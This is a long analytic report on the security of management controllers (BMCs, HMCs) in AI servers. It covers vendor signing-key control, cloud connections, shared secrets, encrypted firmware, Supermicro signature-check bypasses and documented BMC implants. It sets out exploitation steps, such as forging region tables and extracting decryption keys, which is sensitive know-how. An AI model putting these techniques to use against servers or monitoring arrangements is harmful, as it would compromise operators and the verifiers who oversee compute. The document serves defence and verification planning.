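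### NVIDIA's study of AMI's firmware

NVIDIA's security team reported the best-documented flaws in this part of an AI server. The team examined AMI's BMC firmware and produced nine working exploits for 18 vulnerabilities. Together, the exploits cover most of the steps an outsider on the network would need to reach the host. Moore lists the work as a 2023 conference talk by Tereshkin and Zabrocki.

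The first weakness was in the login, where the BMC took slightly longer to reject a username if its first letters were correct. NVIDIA's team could therefore work out valid names from the response times. They then used an IPMI flaw known since 2013 to get data that let them guess the password on their own computers, where no lockout applies.

Once logged in, the team could do much more than an administrator should be able to. The BMC encrypted its stored passwords but kept the keys next to them, so one login was enough to recover every account's password. Another interface let a logged-in user read and change the memory of a running management program.

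The most serious flaw was a memory error in the code that handles login attempts, which let an attacker run their own program on the BMC without logging in. The exploit was fairly easy to write because the firmware lacked protections long standard on ordinary computers, such as placing programs at unpredictable positions in memory.

The team also used the BMC to take over the host. They used the remote console to change how the host started, which gave them a command line without a host password. Secure boot was already off on that machine, but the team found they could also disable it through the BMC. The host's disk was unencrypted and still contained old firmware update files, which helped the team study the BMC further.

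AMI has since patched these flaws. NVIDIA published its own vulnerability notices alongside AMI's so that its customers would not have to wait. The study is still evidence of how little protection a widely used product had. It doesn't apply directly to the GB200 and GB300, which use OpenBMC. It may be more relevant to the DGX B300, because some of the B300's Redfish replies contain fields named after AMI. That suggests its BMC runs AMI's code, though presumably a later, patched version.

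### Flaws in NVIDIA's own controllers

NVIDIA's products have had similar problems. Vulners, a vulnerability database, lists a flaw in the DGX H100's BMC with a severity of 9.8 out of 10. The BMC did not properly check incoming IPMI data, so an attacker on the network might have been able to run code on it without logging in. The severity score measures potential damage, and a separate statistical estimate put the chance of anyone exploiting the flaw at about 0.2%.

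GCVE's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025) records a flaw in the HMC on early firmware for the GB200, GB300 and B300 that might let someone with administrator rights on the host BMC gain them on the HMC too. This would count as a flaw only if NVIDIA intended the two controllers to have separate privileges. NVIDIA's B300 documentation also suggests this intent, since it rules out several kinds of remote restart for the HMC "for security reasons". A server maker's control over the host BMC therefore shouldn't automatically include full control of the GPU board, but a bug can allow it.

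BlueField-3 network cards, one of the products in Moore's attack chain, add a different set of flaws to the tray. In September 2026, Moore's company disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC's IPMI software that let an attacker bypass the login or gain higher privileges. NVIDIA adapts OpenBMC for its products, and the card's BMC supports IPMI, so it offers the type of service in which these flaws occur. NVIDIA also warns customers to change the card's global default password before doing anything else. If an operator secures the host BMC but not the network card, the card may be an easier way into the tray.

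It is less clear how far an attacker could get from the card's BMC, since Lyakhov's attack on the host's memory did not start there.

NVIDIA continued to fix management flaws in 2026:

- In March, its security updates covered a microcontroller in B300 systems, according to AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Megatron LM) Products March 2026 Security Update Advisory* (2026). Cybersecurity Help's *SB20260507109* (2026) describes a flaw in the microcontroller associated with the ConnectX-8 network chip. A remote user could make it stop working. The bulletin rates the severity as low.
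- In September, NVIDIA fixed 14 flaws in its Infrastructure Controller, software that automates the management of whole servers. Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026) reports that the worst, a login built into the software, had a severity of 9.8.

The September flaws may matter more than the March one, even though the Infrastructure Controller isn't a BMC. Software that manages servers in bulk usually needs access to their BMCs, so an attacker who breaks into it may not have to attack each BMC separately.

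### Servers from Cisco and Huawei

Cisco builds the UCS C880A M8 around eight NVIDIA B300 GPUs, and the server's host BMC runs Cisco-branded firmware. In its setup guide, Cisco (2026) divides the firmware inventory into separate lists for the server platform and the HGX board, which also has its own event log. Cisco distributes a single firmware bundle for both. A script logs in to the BMC, updates the BMC, BIOS and GPU firmware, and restarts the server as needed.

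The operator of such a server depends on both Cisco and NVIDIA. Cisco controls the BMC through which everything passes and decides which versions go into the bundle. NVIDIA supplies the GPU board. Lenovo's *Compute tray firmware* describes a similar path on Lenovo's version of the GB300 tray, where administrators update the HMC and check its version through the BMC.

A system without NVIDIA's GPUs would better test whether this layout is universal. Huawei's servers for its Ascend AI processors are the obvious candidate, but there is little public evidence about their controllers. The Huawei BMC firmware that Moore examined ran on a management card from HiSilicon, Huawei's chip subsidiary, so one corporate group supplied both the controller and its software.

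Moore found the undocumented default key in this firmware. The key belongs to an administrator account, still works after a password reset, and is enough to restart the system or upgrade its firmware. Moore's findings concern Huawei's BMC software in general and don't establish how many controllers an Ascend server has or whether its accelerator boards have an equivalent of the HMC.

### How many controllers are in a cluster?

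A GB300 NVL72 rack has 72 GPUs in 18 compute trays, four to a tray. NVIDIA's *Appendix B*, a list of node configurations, lists one host BMC and one BlueField-3 card per tray. Each tray also has an HMC. The rough count below assumes that each rack has nine switch trays and eight power shelves, a common configuration, with one controller in each. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs needs 139 racks (10,008 GPUs).

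| Controller | Per rack | In 139 racks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Host BMC | 18 | 2,502 |
| HMC | 18 | 2,502 |
| BlueField-3 BMC | 18 | 2,502 |
| Switch BMC | 9 | 1,251 |
| Power-shelf controller | 8 | 1,112 |
| **Total** | **71** | **9,869** |

The cluster therefore has almost one management controller for every GPU. The total depends on what counts as a controller. Without the power shelves, which probably have simpler electronics, it falls to 8,757. With two BlueField-3 cards in each compute tray, it rises to 12,371. Counting the separate security chips would add another 15,012 if a GB300 tray has six of them, like the GB200 tray in NVIDIA's example.

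The count leaves out cooling equipment, storage servers and the computers that manage the cluster. It also leaves out the Ethernet switches that connect the controllers to each other, such as the 48-port model that Lenovo Press lists for its GB300 racks.

Clusters of eight-GPU servers have fewer controllers. For 10,000 GPUs, an operator needs 1,250 servers, each with a host BMC and an HMC, which makes 2,500 controllers plus one for every BlueField card. Nobody could inspect thousands of controllers by hand very often, but they run only a few different firmware images. NVIDIA supplies the images for nearly all the controllers in a GB300 cluster. A verifier would have few images to study, but would need a way to confirm that each controller was running one of them.

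## What control does the server maker keep after the sale?

One firmware image can run on thousands of BMCs because they all accept the same publisher's signature. They still accept it after the sale, so the signing key gives the vendor power over the server for as long as it is in use. Some makers also run a cloud service that sends commands to the BMC, build the same secret into every unit, or encrypt the firmware so customers can't read it.

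### The signing key

The server maker's build system combines the maker's own code with code from the chip supplier and the firmware author into one update image. A signing system then computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the image changes, and uses the secret key to turn the digest into a signature. The maker publishes the signed image, and an administrator downloads it and sends it to the BMC.

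*HPE iLO 5 security*, by Gazet, Périgaud and Czarny, describes the rest of the path on iLO 5, the successor to iLO 4. A program on the BMC called the Firmware Update Manager identifies the component to be updated, checks the signature and writes the image to the flash chip. When the BMC restarts, code built into the main chip loads a small first program. That program loads a second one, which starts the operating system and then the management software.

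The signature check uses only the image, its signature and the public key already on the device, so an image that passes on one unit will pass on every unit of that model with the same public key, whichever customer has it. Anyone who has the secret key can therefore sign new firmware that all of those units will accept. In the 10,000-GPU cluster counted earlier, NVIDIA signs the firmware for 6,255 host BMCs, HMCs and switch BMCs.

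Supermicro's *Security Center* lists signed firmware and anti-rollback among the security features of its recent boards. Anti-rollback makes a device refuse older firmware versions, which stops an attacker from reinstalling one with known flaws. It doesn't restrict the holder of the signing key, who can give any new image a higher version number.

A key holder could target one customer while sending the same image to everybody. The BMC can read its board's serial number, so malicious code could activate only on that customer's machines. A laboratory that tested the image on its own server might not detect the code.

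Buyers may also be wrong about who has the key. In July 2024, Supermicro announced a fix for PKFAIL, a problem in which some of its products relied on insecure keys that AMI had generated and supplied as a reference example. Customers who thought only Supermicro held the key were relying on AMI's sample. Those keys were the root of trust for the host firmware, and PKFAIL did not involve the BMC's signing key.

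Somebody still has to install a signed image, which is an important limit on the control the signing key gives the server maker. An operator can refuse an update or wait until other customers have tried it. But refusing every update is hardly practical, because updates also fix flaws that outsiders are exploiting. The operator has to choose between keeping known flaws and installing new code that it can't fully check.

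### Connections to the maker's cloud

A cloud management service can remove that limit by delivering the image as well. The BMC opens a connection to the maker's service over the internet, and the customer's administrators log in to the service to manage all their servers in one place. Because the BMC starts the connection, a firewall that only blocks incoming traffic won't stop it.

HPE's security guide (2025) describes its version, Compute Ops Management, as a cloud service that works with the iLO controller built into each server. iLO 5 has supported the service since January 2022, according to the revision history of HPE's iLO 5 guide. Customers can use the service to apply BIOS, storage, operating system and firmware settings to groups of servers, and to manage the security settings of iLO itself, according to jullienl's *HPE Compute Ops Management Zero-Touch Automation*, a guide to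 scripting the service. HPE Community's *HPE Compute Ops Management* describes an optional feature that automatically updates new servers in a group to a chosen firmware version. HPE has also integrated the service with iLO 7, its controller for the newer Gen12 servers, as staff demonstrated in Techstrong TV's *HPE Server Management with Compute Ops Management and iLO*.

HPE's servers don't appear to join this service unless the customer arranges it. HPE Community's *HPE GreenLake Administration* tells customers to install a recent enough version of iLO 5, check its network connection and set up any firewall rules it needs. They also have to add each server to their account. One customer on the forum reported that a server would not connect even after firewall changes.

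Cisco's equivalent is Intersight. Slides from Cisco (2025) list a connector for the company's BMC, along with cloud services for firmware management and "server actions". Another service handles WebSockets, connections that stay open and carry messages in both directions, which would let the cloud send a command at any time. The highest customer role, account administrator, has full control of the managed devices.

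Whether Cisco's connection is on by default is less clear. On an older generation of servers, the administrator has to enable it in the BMC's menu and then claim the server with an ID and a code, according to Cisco Community instructions. On Cisco's MDS 9000 storage switches, however, the same kind of connector has been on by default since a particular software release, according to Dell's *Connectrix* support article. If the switch can reach the internet, the connector can send information to Intersight and receive control instructions. Switches are not BMCs, but in both cases the maker chooses the defaults in each new version of the firmware, so an operator would have to check the settings again after every update.

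The defaults at HPE and Cisco don't show how Dell's iDRAC or Lenovo's XCC behaves. Operators of Dell and Lenovo servers need to find out whether the BMC can contact its maker, what it accepts in return, and whether it makes contact by default.

Customer roles limit what the operator's own staff can do, but not necessarily what the company running the service can do, since its software enforces the roles and passes on the commands. HPE's guide describes checking authenticity with certificates from HPE's own certificate authority, which can protect a customer from an impostor but not from HPE itself. A maker that runs both the service and the signing system could therefore, in principle, produce an image and deliver it to a connected server. This is an inference from the design, and the maker's contracts and internal controls might make it hard for any one employee to do so.

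Operators can reduce the maker's role by running the service themselves. Cisco offers two versions of Intersight for the customer's own premises, one with further security restrictions, but it still writes the software for both.

### Secrets shared across a product line

Makers also leave passwords and keys in the firmware, and some are the same in every unit. Moore's 2026 research found several, with quite different consequences.

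The Supermicro case starts with a weakness in IPMI. Websites normally store a one-way hash of each password, which can confirm a correct password but can't be turned back into it. The IPMI login calculation uses the password itself, so the BMC has to store it in a recoverable form. Makers encrypt the stored passwords, but the BMC needs the key to read them. Moore compared where three types of firmware keep it:

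| Firmware | Where the key comes from | What one key opens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supermicro | A constant in the firmware image | Password databases across the whole installed base |
| OpenBMC | A file stored next to the passwords | Every account on one unit |
| Lenovo XCC | A security chip on the board | The passwords on that board |

Anyone can download Supermicro's firmware and extract the constant. It doesn't work as a login, and an attacker would also need a copy of a BMC's password database, perhaps from a backup an administrator had exported. Makers can avoid the problem and still meet IPMI's requirements, as Lenovo's design shows.

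The undocumented Huawei key is more dangerous because it works over the network. It belongs to SNMPv3, a protocol for monitoring and configuring network devices, and the same key both authenticates the sender and encrypts messages. Moore rates the finding high risk and lists version 26.06 of Huawei's openUBMC firmware as affected.

Dell's case is milder, and Moore rates the risk as low. Moore found one "provisioning client key" in four generations of controllers, from iDRAC7 to iDRAC10. The name suggests that a BMC uses the key to identify itself when a customer sets up a new server automatically. If every unit has the same key, it can't show which server is connecting, or whether it's a Dell server.

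AMI's firmware has included the private key of a certificate authority that the BMC uses to decide which Redfish clients to trust, so an outsider could use it to issue their own certificates. In Moore's internet scan, 13,669 of the 126,151 hosts used a private key found in published firmware.

Giving each unit its own password avoids most of this, but the maker may still know the password. HPE does this, as does Supermicro on its newer boards, and Moore found that at both companies factory equipment chooses the password and sends it to the BMC. The factory therefore has every password at the moment of production, although Moore's findings don't establish whether anyone keeps a list. Changing the password solves the problem, and most operators seem to do so. Moore still recovered the factory passwords of 694 HPE controllers in service at 84 organisations. He searched only for eight-digit passwords,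 so there may be more among the newer models, which use letters as well.

Moore's slides don't include replies to these findings from Supermicro, Huawei or Dell. Kerner (2026), in *Out of band, out of mind*, described Moore's wider set of vulnerabilities as largely unpatched in August. runZero was still withholding the technical details, so the makers may have been preparing fixes or disputing the findings in private.

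### Encrypted firmware

Researchers found these secrets by reading firmware that the makers had published, and most makers' firmware can still be read this way. Moore collected 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors. For 33 of those vendors, standard tools could extract a complete Linux file system from at least one image.

In early 2020, new versions of HPE's iLO 5 firmware (2.x) appeared in encrypted form, and the tools Gazet, Périgaud and Czarny had used to study earlier versions no longer worked on them. According to HPE's installation notes, customers could upgrade to version 2.10 only from version 1.4x or later, so 1.4x, which they could still read, presumably contained the code for decrypting 2.10.

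The researchers compared versions 1.39 and 1.48 and found that the start-up programs hadn't changed. The update program had, and it now contained a private key that was itself encrypted. From the surrounding code, they worked out three layers of protection:

1. HPE encrypts the firmware with AES, a standard cipher that uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt.
2. The file includes the AES key in encrypted form, and the BMC needs the private key in its update program to recover it.
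3. A passphrase protects the private key, and the BMC computes the passphrase from values inside its own chip.

The firmware files therefore contained everything needed to decrypt them except the values in the chip. To get those values, the researchers needed a real server with a vulnerability. They had an HPE ML110 Gen10 still running old firmware, with a flaw Iooss had reported in 2018 that let a logged-in user read and change the memory of the BMC's command-line program. Gazet and colleagues adapted Iooss's method from iLO 4, read the values and built a tool to decrypt the files. One server was enough, presumably because HPE publishes the same file for all of them and every chip must be able to decrypt it.

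This took the researchers about a week, and then they found more encryption inside. Version 2.10 contains a small loader that decrypts the main management software each time the BMC starts, using a cryptographic processor in the chip. They found no documentation for this processor, so they worked out its functions by experiment and from how the loader used it, and eventually described the complete mechanism. They also found a debug port on the server boards and showed that supply-chain attacks with altered firmware were still possible.

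There are reasonable arguments for encrypting firmware. When a maker fixes a flaw, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find what changed, then attack servers that haven't updated. Gazet and colleagues used the same kind of comparison to find the decryption code. Encryption also protects the maker's trade secrets and makes attacks harder, since even these experienced researchers needed a vulnerable server to get started. Encryption works much less well if the keys are in the same download. Supermicro's X10 boards wrap a configuration backup in four layers of encryption and packaging, but Moore found all the keys to unwrap it in the firmware image.

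The main argument against encrypting firmware is that it also obstructs honest inspection. NVIDIA's team, which studied AMI's firmware without the source code, would have had to break any encryption on the image first. Well-funded attackers can afford to do this, but most customers can't. Huawei's older iBMC firmware is even harder to inspect because its decryption key is in a security chip on the board. Moore found no way to read the firmware from the file alone.

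Encryption may matter more now than it did in 2020, because reading compiled code has become cheaper. Moore gave eight AI models one module of HPE's iLO 4 firmware and checked their results line by line. All eight found six of the twelve weaknesses he was tracking. Two others were each found by only one model, and some models overstated problems or described checks that didn't exist, so the results still needed an expert. But a customer could plausibly afford such a review for any firmware it can read, which leaves encryption as the larger obstacle.

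Encrypting firmware hides the code from criminals, but it also prevents inspectors from reading it. A customer that trusts its supplier may find this acceptable. A customer that distrusts its supplier has less reason to accept it, because the maker can always read its own firmware. A maker could give inspectors a decrypted copy under a confidentiality agreement, but they would then need to confirm that it matched the firmware on the servers.

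### Would a maker use these powers?

According to Kerner, Moore told the DEF CON conference that BMCs are "effectively a sanctioned backdoor". That fairly describes what a BMC can do for whoever controls it, but neither his remark nor the findings above are evidence that makers use BMCs against their customers. Specific accusations, such as the disputed ones against Supermicro, need their own evidence.

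The claim that a maker "could" do something also covers very different situations:

| Power | What the maker still needs | Who else might use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signing key | A way to get the image installed | Anyone who steals or shares the key |
| Cloud connection | A server that its owner has connected | Someone who breaks into the service or a customer's account |
| Shared secret | Access to the BMC's network, or a copy of its data | Anyone who extracts it from the firmware |
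| Encrypted firmware | Another power to conceal | Nobody, since it gives no access |

A maker that holds the signing key has nearly everything it needs to control a server after the sale if the server is connected to the internet. It has much less control, even with the key, if customers keep their BMCs off the internet and test each update.

Governments can try to make a company use a power it would rather not use. In 2016, a US court ordered Apple to help the FBI get into a locked iPhone by writing and signing a special version of its software. Apple resisted, and the government dropped the case after finding another way in, so the court never settled whether it could compel a company to sign firmware. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work. Neither example shows that a server maker has received such a demand, but a secret order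 might leave no public trace. The risk depends on which government has authority over the people who hold the signing key or run the cloud service, who may be in a different country from the factory that built the server.

A server maker usually has a commercial reason not to sabotage a customer, because if caught it would probably lose many others, especially abroad. This deterrent is weaker when sabotage is harder to discover, as when the firmware is encrypted or the maker sends the altered image to only a few machines.

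A maker that signs malicious firmware with its own key risks being blamed for it. If the operator keeps a copy of the image, its signature shows that someone with the maker's key signed it, and the maker would have to argue that the key had been stolen. A deliberate flaw in the firmware is much easier to explain as a mistake, but a rival intelligence service or a researcher like Moore can find it too.

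## How well do signature checks keep unauthorised firmware out?

A signing key gives a maker exclusive control over a BMC's firmware only if the BMC rejects files from everyone else. Between January 2025 and January 2026, researchers got past the signature check on Supermicro boards several times, twice on firmware that Supermicro had just fixed. They exploited how the BMC decided which parts of a file to check, without having the key or breaking the cryptography.

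The case is unusually well documented because Binarly, which sells firmware security software, published its analysis of each flaw and Supermicro confirmed the findings. It also concerns AI servers, since the affected boards include the H13DSG-OM, which Supermicro lists as a product for AMD's MI300X AI accelerator.

### The intended check

When an administrator uploads a new image, the BMC checks it before writing it to the flash chip. Ivanov (2025), in *Broken Trust*, an article for Binarly, divides the check into three steps:

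1. The BMC takes Supermicro's public key from the firmware it is already running, and takes the signature from the new image.
2. It reads a table in the new image that gives the position and size of each region, such as the start-up program and the operating system. It joins the signed regions together and computes a digest of the result.
3. It uses the public key to check that the signature matches the digest. If they match, it installs the image.

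A firmware image has unsigned regions, such as space for settings, so the BMC uses a table to determine which regions to include in the digest. The table comes from the file that the BMC is checking, so an attacker who alters the file can alter the table too.

Suppose an image has five slots, and the BMC always runs the operating system in slot 3.

| Slot | Genuine image | Altered image |
| --- | --- | --- |
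| 1 | Start-up program | Start-up program |
| 2 | Table: "signed content is in 1, 2, 3" | New table: "signed content is in 1, 4, 5" |
| 3 | Operating system | Attacker's operating system |
| 4 | Empty | Genuine table |
| 5 | Empty | Genuine operating system |

The BMC computes the genuine image's digest from slots 1, 2 and 3. It computes the altered image's digest from slots 1, 4 and 5, which contain the same data in the same order. The digest is therefore the same, and Supermicro's signature still matches. The BMC installs the altered image and runs the attacker's operating system from slot 3, leaving the genuine one unused in slot 5.

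A BMC can avoid the problem by keeping its own list of the regions to check. Supermicro already did this on one board, the X12STL-F, according to Binarly's *Check Your BMC Firmware Twice* (2025). Binarly found three designs for the check across Supermicro's products, two of which relied on a table in the new image.

### Three rounds of fixes

| Made public | Flaw | What the BMC failed to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
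| January 2025 | CVE-2024-10237 | That the table listed regions in their proper places |
| September 2025 | CVE-2025-7937 | That it was reading the genuine table |
| September 2025 | CVE-2025-6198 | That the table listed regions in their proper places (in a second design) |
| January 2026 | CVE-2025-12006 | That the digest covered the table it was reading |
| January 2026 | CVE-2025-12007 | That the digest covered the whole table (in the second design) |

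Alexander Tereshkin of NVIDIA, who had also worked on the study of AMI's firmware, found the first flaw. Supermicro described it as a vulnerability in the "authentication design" and listed affected boards from four generations, X11 to X14. Its fix gave the BMC a list of permitted positions and limited which regions could count as signed.

This left open which table the BMC would read. On the X12STW-F board, the BMC searched the image for the table's label and used the first match. Binarly put its own table ahead of the genuine one, with a single entry that listed all the genuine content as the start-up program. The entry's name and position were both on the permitted list. Binarly could then replace the real start-up program, and the BMC ran the replacement.

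The X13SEM-F used the second design, in which the table has a fixed position and lists only signed regions. The BMC didn't check the entries at all, so an attack like the one in the example also worked. Supermicro released fixes for both boards in September 2025.

Those fixes required the table to be in its proper place and to contain an entry covering that place, presumably so that the digest would include the table and any change to it would invalidate the signature. But on both boards, an entry covering a single byte of the table satisfied the rule. On the X12STW-F, the entry didn't even have to count as signed, and Supermicro had removed the restrictions it added after the first flaw.

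According to Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*, Binarly reported the X13SEM-F bypass on 16 October 2025 and Supermicro confirmed it eight days later. The fix arrived in January 2026. For about three months, people at the two companies knew a way, unknown to customers, to install altered firmware on a fully updated board.

In *Have you patched?*, Ivanov (2026) reviewed the January 2026 fixes and concluded that they work. On the X12STW-F, the digest must now cover the entire table that the BMC reads. On the X13SEM-F, the permitted positions are so few, and the maximum image size so small, that an attacker has nowhere to move the genuine content. Ivanov also tried to install older official versions with the flaws, but the BMC rejected them because they contained regions in positions it no longer allows.

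Ivanov's conclusion deserves some weight because Binarly had found the holes in the earlier fixes. However, he describes tests on two boards, and Supermicro's January 2026 bulletin lists about 120 affected boards and modules. The others may use the same code, but an operator with one of them is relying on Supermicro for that to be true.

### Why the root of trust did not help

The update check examines firmware once, when it arrives through the normal update process. A start-up check is potentially stronger because it can detect altered firmware however it got into the flash chip. Supermicro's *Security Features Descriptions* presents the hardware root of trust as the start of a chain that ensures the server boots with legitimate firmware.

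On the X13SEM-F, this chain covered only the bootloader, the small program that loads the operating system. The BMC didn't check the kernel when it started. Binarly changed part of the kernel but not the bootloader, and the BMC ran the changed kernel even with the root of trust turned on.

The BMC's chip can support a longer chain of checks. *Secure and Trusted Boot for ASPEED AST2600 BMC* describes a design in which unchangeable code in the chip checks the bootloader, and the bootloader checks the Linux kernel. The kernel loads the management programs from a file system, which would need its own check.

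Supermicro's root of trust also had other weaknesses:

- **It was off on one board.** The X12STL-F has an AST2600 chip that supports the feature, but Supermicro had not enabled it. Binarly wrote untrusted firmware directly to the flash chip with a hardware programmer, and the BMC ran it. This is the board whose update check did not rely on a table in the image, so a sounder update check gave no protection against somebody with physical access.
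- **Some servers used a test key.** Binarly's *Use of RSA test keys for BMC RoT implementation* reports that several Supermicro servers relied on a key labelled "DO NOT TRUST" for the start-up check, though Binarly didn't show that an outsider had the secret half. Supermicro replied that other code also checked the image with its production keys. CVE-2025-6198 showed that this kind of check could fail as well.
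- **The BMC accepted old firmware.** Supermicro includes rollback prevention in its description of the root of trust, but before the January 2026 fix, Binarly could replace the X13SEM-F's firmware with an older version.

Alex Matrosov, Binarly's chief executive, told SecurityWeek's *Patch Bypassed for Supermicro Vulnerability Allowing BMC Hack* that the findings showed how fragile firmware validation can be even with hardware support. His company sells a product for finding such problems, but the X13SEM-F supports his point. Its root of trust checked the bootloader as designed but not the rest of the firmware, though a buyer could easily have assumed that it did.

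### Two remaining concerns

One of Ivanov's two reservations about the January 2026 fixes was that Supermicro had not changed its signing keys. The newest firmware on both boards used the same public key as earlier versions, so every older image, including those with faulty checks, still had a valid signature. Only the rule about permitted positions stopped an attacker from installing one of them. With a new key, an updated BMC would reject all the older images because their signatures would no longer match.

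Replacing the signing key looks feasible for the update check because the BMC reads the public key from its own firmware. Supermicro could sign one last update with the old key and include the new public key in it. Administrators would have to install that version before any later one, but Supermicro already requires a transitional version on some boards. Replacing a key is much harder when it is tied to the hardware. Binarly (2025) found that some devices still depended on leaked keys for Boot Guard, Intel's start-up check, because manufacturers had fused a fingerprint of the key into the hardware.

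Old signed software is a problem for host firmware as well as BMCs. Matrosov and Pagani, in *Signed and Dangerous*, examined 4,000 recent host firmware images and found that each trusted about 1,500 programs on average. A flaw in any of those programs might let an attacker get around secure boot without forging a signature. They also found 30 versions of a maintenance tool that can modify memory and is trusted by hundreds of devices, and they used such a tool to run unsigned code. BMCs normally accept images from only one publisher, so their list of trusted software is much shorter, but it grows with every release if the key stays the same.

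Ivanov's other reservation is about where the new check runs. On the X13SEM-F, the original check ran in OP-TEE, a protected environment separate from the BMC's main Linux system. Supermicro put the January 2026 additions in an ordinary software library inside the Linux system, so an attacker who already has root access to that system could bypass them. Ivanov could not tell why Supermicro did this.

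Researchers have since found other ways to run code on Supermicro's BMCs. In June 2026, Supermicro disclosed CVE-2026-3820, which a security team at the AI cloud company CoreWeave had found. It lets a BMC administrator run system commands through the email settings. Lutra Security's *Supermicro SMASH service contain an Arbitrary code execution issue* (2026) records another flaw, CVE-2026-3821, which the security company Eclypsium found on two X14 boards. An attacker needs only a low-privilege account to exploit it.

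These two could give an attacker the access Ivanov was worried about, although neither is a flaw in the signature check. Many of the boards affected by CVE-2026-3820 had also needed the January 2026 fixes, but the X13SEM-F is not among them, and Ivanov doesn't say where the new check runs on the other boards. The combination is plausible, but nobody has publicly demonstrated it.

### Who could have used these flaws?

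Binarly says an attacker needed administrator rights on either the BMC or the host's operating system to exploit the Supermicro flaws. Someone without those rights might still have tricked an administrator into installing an altered image. Binarly recommends downloading firmware only from the maker and comparing the file's digest with the one the maker publishes, which would expose an altered image.

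The need for administrator rights also lowered the severity scores. The Hacker News (2025) reported initial medium scores of 6.6 and 6.4 out of 10 for the two September flaws. Supermicro now rates both at 7.2, or high, and gives the January 2026 pair the same score. MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2026) includes a higher score for CVE-2025-12007, 8.4 from CISA, which assumed an attacker with local access but no special privileges.

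Supermicro says it knows of no malicious use of any of these flaws, and CISA's entries in the public records likewise report no known malicious use of the three it assessed. However, GCVE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025) includes an entry from a threat-intelligence feed, KEVIntel, that marks CVE-2025-7937 as exploited, with 70% confidence. The entry is weak evidence of an attack because it describes no incident and notes that CISA had not added the flaw to its own list of exploited flaws.

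The lack of known attacks is only modestly reassuring, because few organisations inspect their BMC firmware and an implant can report a false version number. Binarly has also published the altered images it used as proof, which makes boards still running the old firmware easier to attack.

These limits matter much less in a monitoring agreement, because the operator already has administrator rights on the BMC and the host, and physical access to the board. The signature check may be the main obstacle to the operator installing firmware that reports false readings, so a verifier can't treat a flaw that only administrators can exploit as less urgent, as a company worried about outsiders reasonably could.

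An inspector who copied the altered image from the flash chip and checked its signature with Supermicro's original, faulty method would also find it valid. Comparing each region of the image with the official release would reveal the change.

### How other makers' checks fail

Supermicro's mistake was fairly subtle. Moore compares the update and restore processes of several makers, without naming them, and some of their failures are much simpler.

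| What Moore found | Why it lets an attacker in |
| --- | --- |
| The only protection he found on a firmware image was a checksum | A checksum detects accidental damage, and anyone who changes the file can recalculate it |
| The BMC calculates a checksum for a configuration backup, then ignores the result | An altered backup passes |
| The BMC reads the public key from a file that users can replace | An attacker can supply their own key and sign with it |
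| The checking code has a memory error | A malformed file can attack the BMC before the check finishes |
| The host's start-up environment offers another route | The attacker doesn't need to pass the BMC's firmware check |

None of these checks verifies who made the file. Supermicro's code has also had memory errors of this kind. In addition to CVE-2024-10237, Tereshkin reported two places in the code where an oversized value in an uploaded image could overrun the BMC's memory during verification.

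The ignored checksum matches Moore's attack on Supermicro boards, which uses a doctored backup. That attack doesn't change the firmware, so even a perfect firmware signature check would not detect it. Resetting the BMC doesn't remove the attacker's code. To keep out unauthorised code, a maker also has to protect the settings and scripts that its signed firmware loads.

Moore's comparison covers only failures, so it doesn't show how many makers' checks are sound. A working signature check forces an attacker to find a flaw or steal a key, and in the Supermicro case each fix blocked the previously demonstrated attack.

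### Flaw or deliberate back door?

A state that distrusts Supermicro might see this history as sabotage. The BMCs accepted altered firmware on several generations of boards, two rounds of fixes still left a way to install it, and one of those fixes removed an earlier protection. A programmer who wanted to keep a backdoor while appearing to remove it could have written much the same code.

Ordinary error explains this history at least as well as a deliberate back door does. Programmers often trust information in a file before checking that the file is genuine. The first two rounds of fixes look like attempts to block the specific attacks researchers had demonstrated, rather than to correct the underlying mistake. Supermicro also credited the researchers and published bulletins about the flaws, which would be odd if the flaws were deliberate.

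Another reason to think the flaws were accidental is that a maker that can sign any image doesn't need to bypass its own signature check, except perhaps to keep its signature off a malicious image. A bypass would be more useful to somebody who could influence the code but had no access to the signing key, such as an employee working for an intelligence service. Nothing published suggests that this happened at Supermicro, but examining the code alone can't rule it out.

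A verifier can deal with the risk without knowing whether a flaw was deliberate, because an operator can exploit an accidental flaw just as easily. It matters more who knows about the flaw before a fix is available. Supermicro knew about the X13SEM-F bypass months before its customers did, and if a maker is in the operator's country, the operator or its government might also learn of a flaw months before the verifier does.

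The verifier could require independent testers to try installing altered images on each new firmware release before operators adopt it. Binarly did roughly this with Supermicro's fixes and found the first two rounds inadequate. Such tests can expose a faulty check whether the fault was accidental or planted, but they will miss any bypass the testers don't think to try.

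## Which attacks on these controllers have been documented?

Researchers have broken into BMCs far more often than anyone has caught an attacker doing so. The evidence for the public cases varies widely in quality. Analysts recovered the malicious code in one case, while another is based on a short notice from a government agency.

| Case | When | Public evidence | Attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
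| Ransomware, including JungleSec | From 2018 | Signs of infection on BMC login pages | Unnamed criminals |
| iLOBleed | 2020–2021 | Malicious firmware from HPE servers | Unknown |
| CVE-2024-54085 | By June 2025 | A CISA listing without details | Unknown |
| Supermicro boards | 2010–2015, disputed | Mostly anonymous sources | China, according to Bloomberg |
| NSA implants | About 2008 | A leaked catalogue | The NSA, through host firmware |

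Ransomware gangs can attack servers through a BMC's ordinary features. JungleSec used IPMI to get into servers, according to Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant*. Eclypsium also found 7,799 HPE controllers exposed to the internet, 44 of which showed obvious signs of ransomware on their login pages. An implant takes much more work, because the attacker has to rewrite the controller's firmware and keep it running.

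### iLOBleed

On 28 December 2021, the Tehran-based company Amnpardaz published its analysis of iLOBleed, calling it the first report, to its knowledge, of real-world malware in the firmware of HPE's iLO controllers. Amnpardaz had investigated several incidents since 2020 in which an attacker hid inside these controllers, according to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers*. The victims were Iranian organisations, and Amnpardaz has said nothing more about them.

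According to IT World Canada's summary of the analysis, the attacker changed several of HPE's firmware modules and added a malicious one. The implant was in iLO 4, which HPE built into its Gen8 and Gen9 servers. These servers have no secure boot with a trusted key in the hardware, so nothing stopped the controller from starting the altered firmware.

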